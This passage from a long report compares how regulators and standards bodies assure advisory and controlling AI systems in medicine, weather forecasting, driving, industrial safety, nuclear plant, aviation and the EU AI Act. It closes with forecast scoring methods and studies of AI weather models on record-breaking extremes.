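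The policy is also circular. The FDA tolerates a single answer where only one option is clinically appropriate, but often the software itself determines which options are appropriate. One of the agency's examples is a program that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the program wrongly rules out the right diagnosis, the doctor sees one confident answer and no sign of alternatives. A ranked list might have included the right diagnosis in second place. The guidance does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate, or how the FDA would check.

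On balance, the tolerance is reasonable where a published guideline leaves one option and the doctor can read that guideline, but it is much harder to defend where a learned model has ruled out the alternatives. The FDA does not treat software differently just because it uses a learned model. Its guidance mentions AI only briefly, as one of the methods a developer might need to summarise. Officials said in March that software built on a large language model may meet criterion 4 if it lets the professional review the basis of its advice.

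### What a regulated product must show

If advisory software counts as a device and no policy of discretion covers it, the evidence its developer must provide depends on its risk class. Class III, the highest of the FDA's three risk classes, normally requires a full application with evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most advisory software that needs review falls into class II. Its developer usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. A product with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, as the retinal screening program IDx-DR did. The FDA then writes requirements for that type of product, and later products can show equivalence to the first one.

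In 2020, the FDA moved programs that mark suspicious areas on scans from class III to class II. Developers must describe the algorithm and its limitations, test it with methods they fixed in advance, and show that it improves clinicians' performance in reading the images. A program that finds many tumours but distracts radiologists from others could do well when tested alone and still fail this last requirement. Developers of exempt software do not have to meet an equivalent requirement, although the software's safety depends just as much on its user.

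The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, takes a more general approach and asks for three kinds of evidence for medical software. Developers need to show that the output has a valid link to the medical condition, that the software calculates the output correctly, and that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients. A heart-risk program could meet the first two requirements and fail the third if its developers had studied only men under 60 and then sold it for everyone.

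The FDA adopted this approach as its own guidance in 2017 and withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, as Sheppard Mullin reports. Yet the 29 January text still lists the IMDRF document among the policies the agency intends to be consistent with. The withdrawal removed a convenient statement of what counts as good clinical evidence but left the requirements for particular device types in place.

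### Grades for informing, driving and deciding

US law classifies advisory software as either a device or not a device. The IMDRF's 2014 scheme is finer, grading software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output contributes to the decision. The FDA guidance refers developers to this scheme for further advice on risk.

Software informs clinical management when it supplies background or options and triggers no immediate or near-term action. It drives management when its output guides the next test or treatment, for example when it sorts patients by urgency. Software at the top of the scale treats or diagnoses, and people act directly on its output. Grade IV carries the highest risk.

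| Patient's condition | Informs | Drives | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

The heart programs would probably get very different grades in this table. The one that estimates risk over many years informs a discussion about a serious condition, which makes it grade I. The one that predicts the next 24 hours drives urgent care for a critical condition, which makes it grade III. The sepsis alarm would also be grade III, as would IDx-DR, which diagnoses a serious condition but controls no actuator.

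The scheme therefore captures decision authority better than physical authority. Its grades depend on the purpose the developer states, a weakness it shares with the US criteria. A program that "informs" decisions according to its developer may drive them on a crowded ward at night, where staff treat the patients with the highest scores first and never open the explanation.

### Who may issue a weather warning

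The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, does not license forecasting software. Its rules on warnings cover what its member states and territories and their weather services do.

In October 2025, an extraordinary session of the World Meteorological Congress strengthened the WMO's Technical Regulations by adding a section on early warnings. WMO Secretary-General Celeste Saulo informed members of the change in *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress* (Saulo, 2026). Members must set up warning services and designate official providers with clearly defined responsibilities (WMO, 2026). The WMO and the International Telecommunication Union run a register that gives each official provider a unique identifier for its alerts, so a broadcaster or phone network can check that a flood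 alert comes from the responsible authority.

The same session decided to develop a new strategy to bring AI into the WMO's global network of forecasting centres, according to the WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025). It also called on companies, universities and governments to develop AI tools together, on the principle that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them. The delegates recognised that AI systems still had considerable difficulty with local, high-impact weather, which is often the subject of warnings.

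The WMO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) states that human experts "remain responsible" for evaluating AI outputs, interpreting uncertainty and taking account of local vulnerabilities. It also states that national services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings.

These rules assign responsibility, which is useful when two forecasts conflict and the public needs one instruction. They don't show that the responsible forecaster can detect a bad AI forecast. An official identifier proves who sent a warning, but the warning can still be wrong. To check accuracy, weather services depend on verification, the routine comparison of forecasts with the weather that followed.

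### How a centre approves an AI model

No outside regulator has to approve a forecast model before a weather centre uses it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) calls rigorous verification essential before operational use, but its expert bodies are still developing ways to compare AI models with physics-based ones. They plan to assess forecast skill, physical consistency, robustness, and performance across regions and types of event. The WMO has published no single pass mark, so the centre that wants to use the model also judges whether it is ready.

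Weather centres test AI models by adapting the procedure they already use for upgrades to physics-based models. Scientists run the new model on past dates that were not in its training data. They then run it in real time beside the current system, compare both with observations, and check that it delivers forecasts reliably and on schedule. Forecasters and other users see the trial output before the centre declares the model operational.

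The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves many national weather services, began a trial of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System in 2023 by publishing experimental forecasts, and made the first version operational in February 2025. A version that produces a range of possible forecasts followed in July. ECMWF kept its physics-based model running alongside them, which gives forecasters an independent check and a fallback. A World Meteorological Organization presentation also lists AICON, the German weather service's AI model, as operational.

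How forecasting models are compared can change the result. Brocker (2026) describes a 2024 evaluation by Ben Bouallègue and colleagues of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Earlier studies had typically started AI models from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is produced afterwards, so forecasters don't have it when they make a forecast. The 2024 evaluation started Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model from the same operational data, so differences in their scores came from the models rather than the starting data.

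Verification also has to cover failures that are less likely in physics-based models. The WMO's *Forecasting the Future* explains that AI models' dependence on training data raises doubts about whether they generalise, perform fairly across regions and respect the known dynamics of the atmosphere. A good average score can hide all three problems. For example, a model may predict temperature well across Europe and still produce winds that don't fit its own pressure field.

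AI forecasts could help most in countries that can't afford a large physics-based system, because they are cheap to run. But the models may perform worse in regions with few observations, and local forecasters there also have less data to check them against. In a pilot project in Malawi, forecasters produce their own forecasts with a Norwegian AI model, compare them with existing ones and judge how useful they are for warnings. Unlike a global score, this tests the model where people will use it.

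Weather services face less outside scrutiny than American medicine before a model enters use, but they get feedback much faster afterwards. A centre can score a three-day forecast on the fourth day, whereas a doctor may wait years to learn whether a heart-risk estimate was right, and treatment may have changed the outcome by then. Fast feedback makes it easier to justify letting weather services approve their own models, at least for common weather. Destructive storms are rare in any one place, so a centre may see very few before it has to rely on a model's warning of another.

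Weather forecasters also differ in how much time they have to review a model's advice, which the WMO's statement on human responsibility does not reflect. A hurricane forecaster has days to compare models. In nowcasting, which predicts heavy rain, lightning or strong winds over the next minutes or hours, the forecaster may have to issue a warning almost at once. By the FDA's reasoning under criterion 4, a person with so little time cannot independently review the advice, so assurance would have to come mainly from tests of the model's performance. The WMO reports that many AI nowcasting tools are still in testing, evaluation or pilot use.

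## Rules for systems that drive, fly, dose or run plant

Rules for advisory software mostly depend on whether a person can review its output. When a system controls an actuator directly, regulators also need to know what it will do if something fails and nobody intervenes. Driving is the clearest example, because the United Nations has separate regulations for cars that assist a driver, cars that drive themselves on one kind of road, and cars that do all the driving.

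### Driver assistance

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on UN vehicle regulations. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers SAE level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises. The driver remains responsible even when the car itself starts a manoeuvre such as a lane change.

The regulation relies on the driver to compensate for some of the system's limits. UNECE accepts, for example, that a car may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules. The wording of each requirement shows how strictly it binds. A car must always meet a requirement that begins "the system shall", whereas "shall aim to" allows for circumstances that prevent compliance. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are hard to test, so assessors examine the design instead.

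Because safety depends on the driver, the car has to monitor the driver. It checks for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, gives warnings, and comes to a complete stop if the driver does not respond. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring cannot detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, and that drivers supervise a better system less closely. In the simple model of human checks, *m*, the share of errors that the driver misses, may therefore rise as the system's error rate *e* falls.

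An approval authority relies on an audit of the manufacturer's documents, on track and road tests, and on the manufacturer's monitoring of cars in use. Manufacturers must provide educational material, though UNECE admits that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read and understand it.

Governments have since widened what these systems may do. A first series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, provides for manoeuvres that the car initiates and lets it skip requests for the driver to hold the wheel. A second series, submitted for a vote in June 2026, would extend car-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's delegate expressed concern that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, and China's delegate asked whether there was evidence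 that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied, without answering China's question, that each series adds new uses and isn't meant to correct safety deficiencies.

### Automated lane keeping

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that drive in place of the driver. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate opposing traffic. The original text also limited them to passenger cars and to 60 kilometres an hour, but later amendments relaxed both limits.

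Since the driver may stop watching the road, UNECE sets numerical limits for the car. At 60 kilometres an hour, it must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front, a gap of 1.6 seconds. Its sensors must reach at least 46 metres ahead. Leaving aside reaction time, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can stop within about that distance by braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is much gentler than an emergency stop. The car must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in clear view at up to 5 kilometres an hour. Where UNECE gives no specific limit, the car must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

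The driver must still be able to take over. The system treats the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it demands a handover. A driver who falls asleep might not receive that demand until 45 seconds after the last sign of being awake, during which a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 750 metres.

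Such a delay would be dangerous in a level 2 car, where the driver is supposed to catch the system's errors. A car approved under Regulation 157 keeps driving during the delay and while it demands that the driver take over. The demand suspends any film or other distraction on the car's own screens, and the warning intensifies within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and stops.

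The car has to record each activation, override and handover demand, along with the reason for the demand. After a crash, this record can help investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) for cars at SAE levels 3 to 5. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains why there are two regulations. Regulation 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. GTR 26 is for countries outside that arrangement, including the United States, Canada and China. American and Canadian manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and GTR 26 binds them only if their governments write it into national rules.

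The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to its member governments as a draft on 30 July. The regulation becomes binding in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. That is later than the timing given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

The United States voted on GTR 26 but has no duty to copy it into its own rules. Each country decides what to incorporate and gives written notice if it can't, as the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into regulations. China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems on 30 July that applies to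 new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

The new texts distinguish driving features that need a person ready to take over from features that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a car with the first kind of feature must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

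Neither text has an equivalent of Regulation 157's table of following distances. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and its driving must not cause collisions, but Sidley notes that GTR 26 sets no quantitative performance requirements. A regulator can list most of what happens on a divided highway at low speed, but nobody has managed to do that for a city. The rules therefore require the manufacturer to explain why its own evidence is sufficient.

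### The evidence a manufacturer must provide

Part of the evidence concerns the company rather than the car. Each manufacturer needs a safety management system, which sets out the responsibilities and procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car leaves service. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. It also covers suppliers, because a camera maker that changes a lens can affect the images the driving software receives.

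The safety case, the term in driving rules for an assurance case, must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and describe its operating domain, including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. The rules also assume that the software doesn't learn in the car in ways that change how it drives, since such learning would soon make the safety case inaccurate.

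The manufacturer must support the case with simulation, track tests and tests on public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a child running into the road, but the results mean little if the simulated camera works better in the rain than the real one. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulation tools are credible. Engineers can compare simulated braking distances with those measured on a track, and road tests may turn up situations that nobody thought to simulate.

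UN working groups have been drafting guidance on how to judge these tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of a collision during testing and, if the system contributed, show that it had dealt with the problem before approval. Another would let authorities run their own confirmatory tests inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it. The people who try out the system should resemble its future users and not all be engineers. An earlier version of the advice on fallback tests referred to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, but the European Commission proposed removing the reference. Manufacturers would then have to justify the number of test scenarios without a common statistical standard.

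After launch, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain among the reportable events. It must also be possible to disable the automated system remotely and keep it disabled until someone authorises its return. Remote disabling matters for a fleet running the same software because a fault found in one car probably exists in all of them.

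### Objections to the driving rules

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry body, supported adopting GTR 26 but criticised much of the draft. Its main complaint was that the draft compared systems with a competent and careful driver without defining that driver's performance or explaining how a manufacturer should show that its system matches it. The Alliance also called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because a sensor can become obscured and other road users can behave unpredictably. It wanted a standard based on unreasonable risk instead.

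Some of its complaints were more specific. The draft asked for the qualifications of individual simulation staff but didn't define how much validation was sufficient. It required an independent review of the safety case without specifying whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. The reporting threshold of "medical attention" might include someone who went to a pharmacy for a bandage.

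The Alliance represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but its point about the benchmark is strong. Without an agreed measure, two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The Alliance is also right that good procedures do not guarantee a minimum level of safety. But it offers no numerical standard to replace them, and it cites NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for one do not yet exist. Until they do, regulators have to judge the manufacturer's argument and revise that judgement using reports after launch. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, takes a similar view in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It calls the rules a beginning and expects the real test to come from experience on the road.

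Governments are already working on changes. In October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements had no provision for assessing them, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, want the driving system to keep safe control until the handover to the user is complete. They warn that the present text could be misread as requiring the car to begin a handover whenever a user asks, even if the user isn't available to drive. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end driving, in which a single learned model does everything from detecting the road to deciding how to drive. After a crash, investigators may find it hard to establish which part of the model's reasoning went wrong. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the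 possible adoption date for the accompanying guidance.

### Integrity levels in industry

Industrial engineers have long used numerical targets, which the new driving rules lack. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when its pressure rises too far. Engineers work out how much risk the safety function must remove, then assign it one of four integrity levels.

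| Integrity level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

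Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every ten years and the shutdown system fails once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which is within level 3. On average, the system would fail during a dangerous rise once in 20,000 years. The Maeslant Barrier's limit of one wrong decision to stay open in 100,000 is at the strictest end of level 4.

The hourly figures are for functions such as controlling a machine's speed, where a failure can cause harm at any moment. Even low rates add up across many machines. If 10,000 machines run all year and each has one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, together they will have about one dangerous failure a year.

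These calculations work best for hardware, because components wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, so IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing techniques for software that become stricter at higher levels. Many of these techniques assume that an assessor can trace written requirements through the code, which isn't possible with a learned model. The standard also recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

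### Where AI sits in a safety system

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), from the two main international standards bodies, offers guidance on this problem but sets no requirements. Engineers who follow it first decide what part the AI plays in the safety system, which the report calls the usage level.

| Usage level | Part played by the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety system and can make its decisions | Stops a robot when it recognises a person nearby |
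| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Diagnoses a worn sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Generates test cases |
| C | Lies outside the safety system but can affect it | Runs a reactor badly, so that the emergency shutdown has to act more often |
| D | Lies outside and cannot affect it | Forecasts sales on a separate computer |

The engineers then put the technology into one of three classes. They can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, the existing standards aren't enough, but additional known methods can make up the difference. For class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

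A simple decision tree with a dozen branches might be class I, since an engineer can read every branch. A neural network that detects people near a robot might be class II if its developers can show that extra testing and monitoring reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 identifies no adequate way to assure class III technology in any use that can affect safety.

Engineers can use usage level and class together to work around the limits of a learned model. If they cannot justify a neural network as a robot's emergency stop, they can let it plan the robot's movements and have a conventional light curtain cut the power when someone comes too close. The network is then at level C, and the emergency stop does not depend on it. The engineers still have to show that the network won't trigger the light curtain so often that the safety calculation fails.

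The engineer must still decide whether the extra methods for class II are good enough, which is the hardest judgement in the classification. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025.

### Nuclear plant and industrial control

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) with its American and Canadian counterparts. The three regulators consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and what its failure could cause. A program that drafts maintenance notes needs much less scrutiny than one that could change a reactor's cooling. A system with little autonomy can still be high-risk, because an operator may act on a wrong recommendation about cooling.

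Engineers have no accepted way to calculate the failure probability of a learned model, so a nuclear operator can't simply assign the model a figure from the IEC 61508 table and add it to the plant's safety calculation. The regulators instead favour designs in which conventional systems keep the plant safe when the AI fails. If the safety case assumes that the AI may fail at any time, the operator can't also use the AI to justify removing another layer of protection.

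In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as pumps in a waterworks. The agencies ask operators to establish whether they need AI at all, test it before use, keep people responsible, and plan how to run the plant safely if the AI fails. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

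They also prefer sending data out of the control network to the AI over giving the AI access to the network. At a waterworks, a program outside the network could read pump data and recommend a new setting without being able to apply it. Someone who hacked the program could mislead the operator but could not directly open a valve. If the program had access to the network, the attacker would have a route to the actuators.

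### Aviation

In a large passenger aircraft, certification rules require any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean no more than one in a billion flight hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophe. An AI system has to meet these requirements like any other equipment.

EASA proposed its first detailed rules for AI in November 2025, in NPA 2025-07. The rules would cover learned models at levels 1 and 2 of EASA's AI scale. Applicants would have to show that their training data suit the task, that the model performs adequately throughout its operating domain, and that users can understand and work with its output. The notice also translates the EU's requirements for high-risk AI into terms that aviation engineers can apply.

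The requirements increase with the system's authority. At level 1B, where the AI helps a pilot choose an action, the pilot needs an explanation that is useful at that moment. At level 2A, the system acts under the pilot's direction, so the pilot must also be able to monitor and override it. At level 2B, the system must also propose alternatives and respond sensibly when the pilot rejects one. For level 3, the proposed paper of June 2026 adds the delegated oversight described earlier.

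Under EASA's principle, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The principle comes from established practice in aviation software. If engineers use a program to write flight software and then check all of it as if a person had written it, they don't depend on the program being right. If they skip some checks because they trust the program, its errors could reach the aircraft, so the program needs qualification. A tool that only searches for errors generally needs less qualification than one that writes flight software, because it can miss a mistake but can't add one.

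This principle helps advisory tools on the ground more than systems in flight. An engineer can spend a week checking a generated design, but a pilot can't fully verify each control-surface movement before it happens.

### Medical devices that adjust treatment

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as a ventilator that raises the oxygen supply when the patient's blood oxygen falls. Like the agency's guidance on decision support, this document is not binding.

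When a device adjusts treatment automatically, as in automated insulin delivery, a false sensor reading can lead directly to the wrong treatment. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to consider how the device will detect bad measurements, for example from a sensor that has slipped off a patient's finger, and how it will respond. The device may need a fallback mode, such as a fixed setting that keeps the patient safe until a clinician arrives.

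Manufacturers also have to consider how patients respond to treatment. A drug that lowers blood pressure may take several minutes to work, and a controller designed for an immediate effect could keep increasing the dose in the meantime. Patients differ in how quickly and strongly they respond, so one successful trial on an average patient is weak evidence that the controller will work for others. The FDA discusses simulated patients as a way to test a wider range of responses, but the manufacturer must show that the simulation represents real patients well enough for the purpose.

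The safety argument for an automated treatment device still has to account for the clinician. The FDA warns that clinicians may lose track of the patient's condition, become complacent or lose the skill to adjust the treatment themselves. These effects matter most when the device reaches its limits and returns control to a clinician who may not have been following the treatment.

### The EU AI Act

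The EU's AI Act (2024) applies across industries, but it doesn't divide systems into those that advise and those that act. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component, which the Act defines as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. If a regulated product, such as a medical device, needs assessment by an independent body, AI that is a safety component of the product or the product itself is high-risk. AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity is also high-risk.

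Advisory software can fall into the same category as control software. The Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure. A program that only alerts an operator to falling pressure might be high-risk even though it cannot turn on a pump.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules, which is why EASA refers to them in NPA 2025-07.

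The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible in a way that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise automation bias and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. A stop button works for a factory robot but not for an insulin pump, which has to keep treating the patient. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that those people must catch.

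The Act originally applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Requirements that appear when a system acts

The requirements in this table have little or no counterpart in the rules for software that only advises.

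| Requirement | Where it appears | Example of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or reach another safe state if the person does not respond | UN driving regulations | The driver has fallen asleep |
| Check that a person is ready before a handover | Regulation 157; Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | The car returns control to an empty seat |
| Keep physical actions within set limits | Regulation 157 | The car follows too closely to brake in time |
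| Meet a target for dangerous failures | IEC 61508; aircraft certification | A shutdown valve sticks open |
| Continue safe treatment after a fault | FDA guidance on closed-loop devices | The sensor slips off and the dose keeps rising |
| Record whether the person or the system was in control | Regulation 157; Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Nobody can establish who was driving in a crash |
| Allow the system to be disabled remotely | Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | A software fault affects every car in a fleet |

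## Testing forecasts and diagnoses against known outcomes

The easiest way to get evidence about a system is usually to run it on cases with known outcomes and measure its errors. This works well for forecasting storms and diagnosing diseases, but poorly for driving.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of a yes-or-no event gives a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

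Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and forecasters average the score over many days. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average of 0.21 by forecasting 70% and 0.30 by forecasting 100%. Statisticians call a score proper when forecasters can expect their best result by reporting the probability they believe, as they can here.

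For quantities such as temperature, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). As Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain, it is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. If *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and *o*(*z*) is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, then:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − *o*(*z*)]² d*z*

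Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 30 and 34 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 33. At every threshold between 30 and 34, the forecast probability is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared error over those 4 degrees, giving 0.25 × 4 = 1 degree. A forecast of 32 degrees would also score 1, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the observed temperature.

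Scores for forecasts of rare events mean little without a comparison. If a temperature record is broken in one of every 1,000 cases, a forecaster who always gives it no chance has an average Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent even though the forecasts are useless. Researchers therefore report how much lower one model's score is than another's on the same cases. They also check calibration, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, because a model can score better than another and still be badly calibrated.

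### Why extreme cases can't be scored alone

The public tends to judge forecasters after disasters. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists over the lack of a warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later. If forecasters are judged only after disasters, their best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

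Testing forecasts only against extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, one-third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly and forecast it. Another added 2.5 to that forecast every time, a large error when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the second's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

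Extreme outcomes are usually partly due to chance, which no forecaster can predict. In this simulation, even the best possible forecast averages only one-third of the eventual outcome. Its average shortfall therefore grows with the outcome, from 1.33 when the outcome is 2 to 2 when the outcome is 3.

One remedy is to keep every case and change the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up a forecast's errors only at thresholds beyond a limit fixed in advance, such as the local temperature record. If the record is 40 degrees and the day reaches only 38, the score still penalizes the false alarm in a forecast that gave a high chance of reaching 41.

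### The dispute over record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so it matters whether they can forecast more extreme weather than any in that period. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested FuXi, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. They took the 1979 to 2017 records for each grid cell and calendar month from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke them. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave counts many times because it covers many cells.

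The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, across all the weather of 2020. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (the interval between the forecast and the event), with the largest advantage at short lead times. The AI models forecast too few records, and the further a record was broken, the more they understated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data.

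The simulation also produces a growing shortfall for a perfect forecaster, so the shortfall doesn't establish a cap. Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and made other checks. They counted false alarms as well as misses and compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still performed better.

Two studies from October 2026 raise a different objection. Each of the three AI models gives a single value, and developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40 degrees and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42, the best forecast by that measure is 39, so the model would not forecast a record. HRES forecasts one physically possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast 42. A fairer test would use probabilities from each model.

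In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made 12 to 120 hours ahead, against known outcomes. They compared two Google DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts that together show a range of possible weather. At 72 hours, the Brier score for record heat, a measure of error in probability forecasts, was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for GenCast than for the ECMWF ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than all 50 ECMWF forecasts, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast and 11% to 21% were hotter than every GenCast forecast.

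Weather services rarely use a raw ensemble, so Wessel and colleagues also corrected it statistically, using its past errors. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models did, but its Brier score was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's. It missed fewer records than the raw ensemble partly because it forecast about 40% more records than occurred.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also used data from 2022 but included cold and wind. It compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The table gives each AI model's threshold-weighted CRPS relative to the ECMWF ensemble, with ERA5 as the truth.

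| Type of record | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | All four better, by 18% to 34% | All four better, by 2% to 10% |
| Cold | All four better, by 34% to 41% | All four better, by 9% to 17% |
| Wind | Three better, by 16% to 19%; GenCast-mini 29% worse | Three better; GenCast-mini worse |
| Wind far beyond the old record | Three better; GenCast-mini 37% worse | Only ArchesWeatherGen better |

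For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%, but only 28 cases in the year were that extreme. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was broken. It gave a record less probability in those cases, which spares people false alarms. When a record was broken, it was hardly better than the physics-based ensemble.

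### When the reference data reverse a ranking

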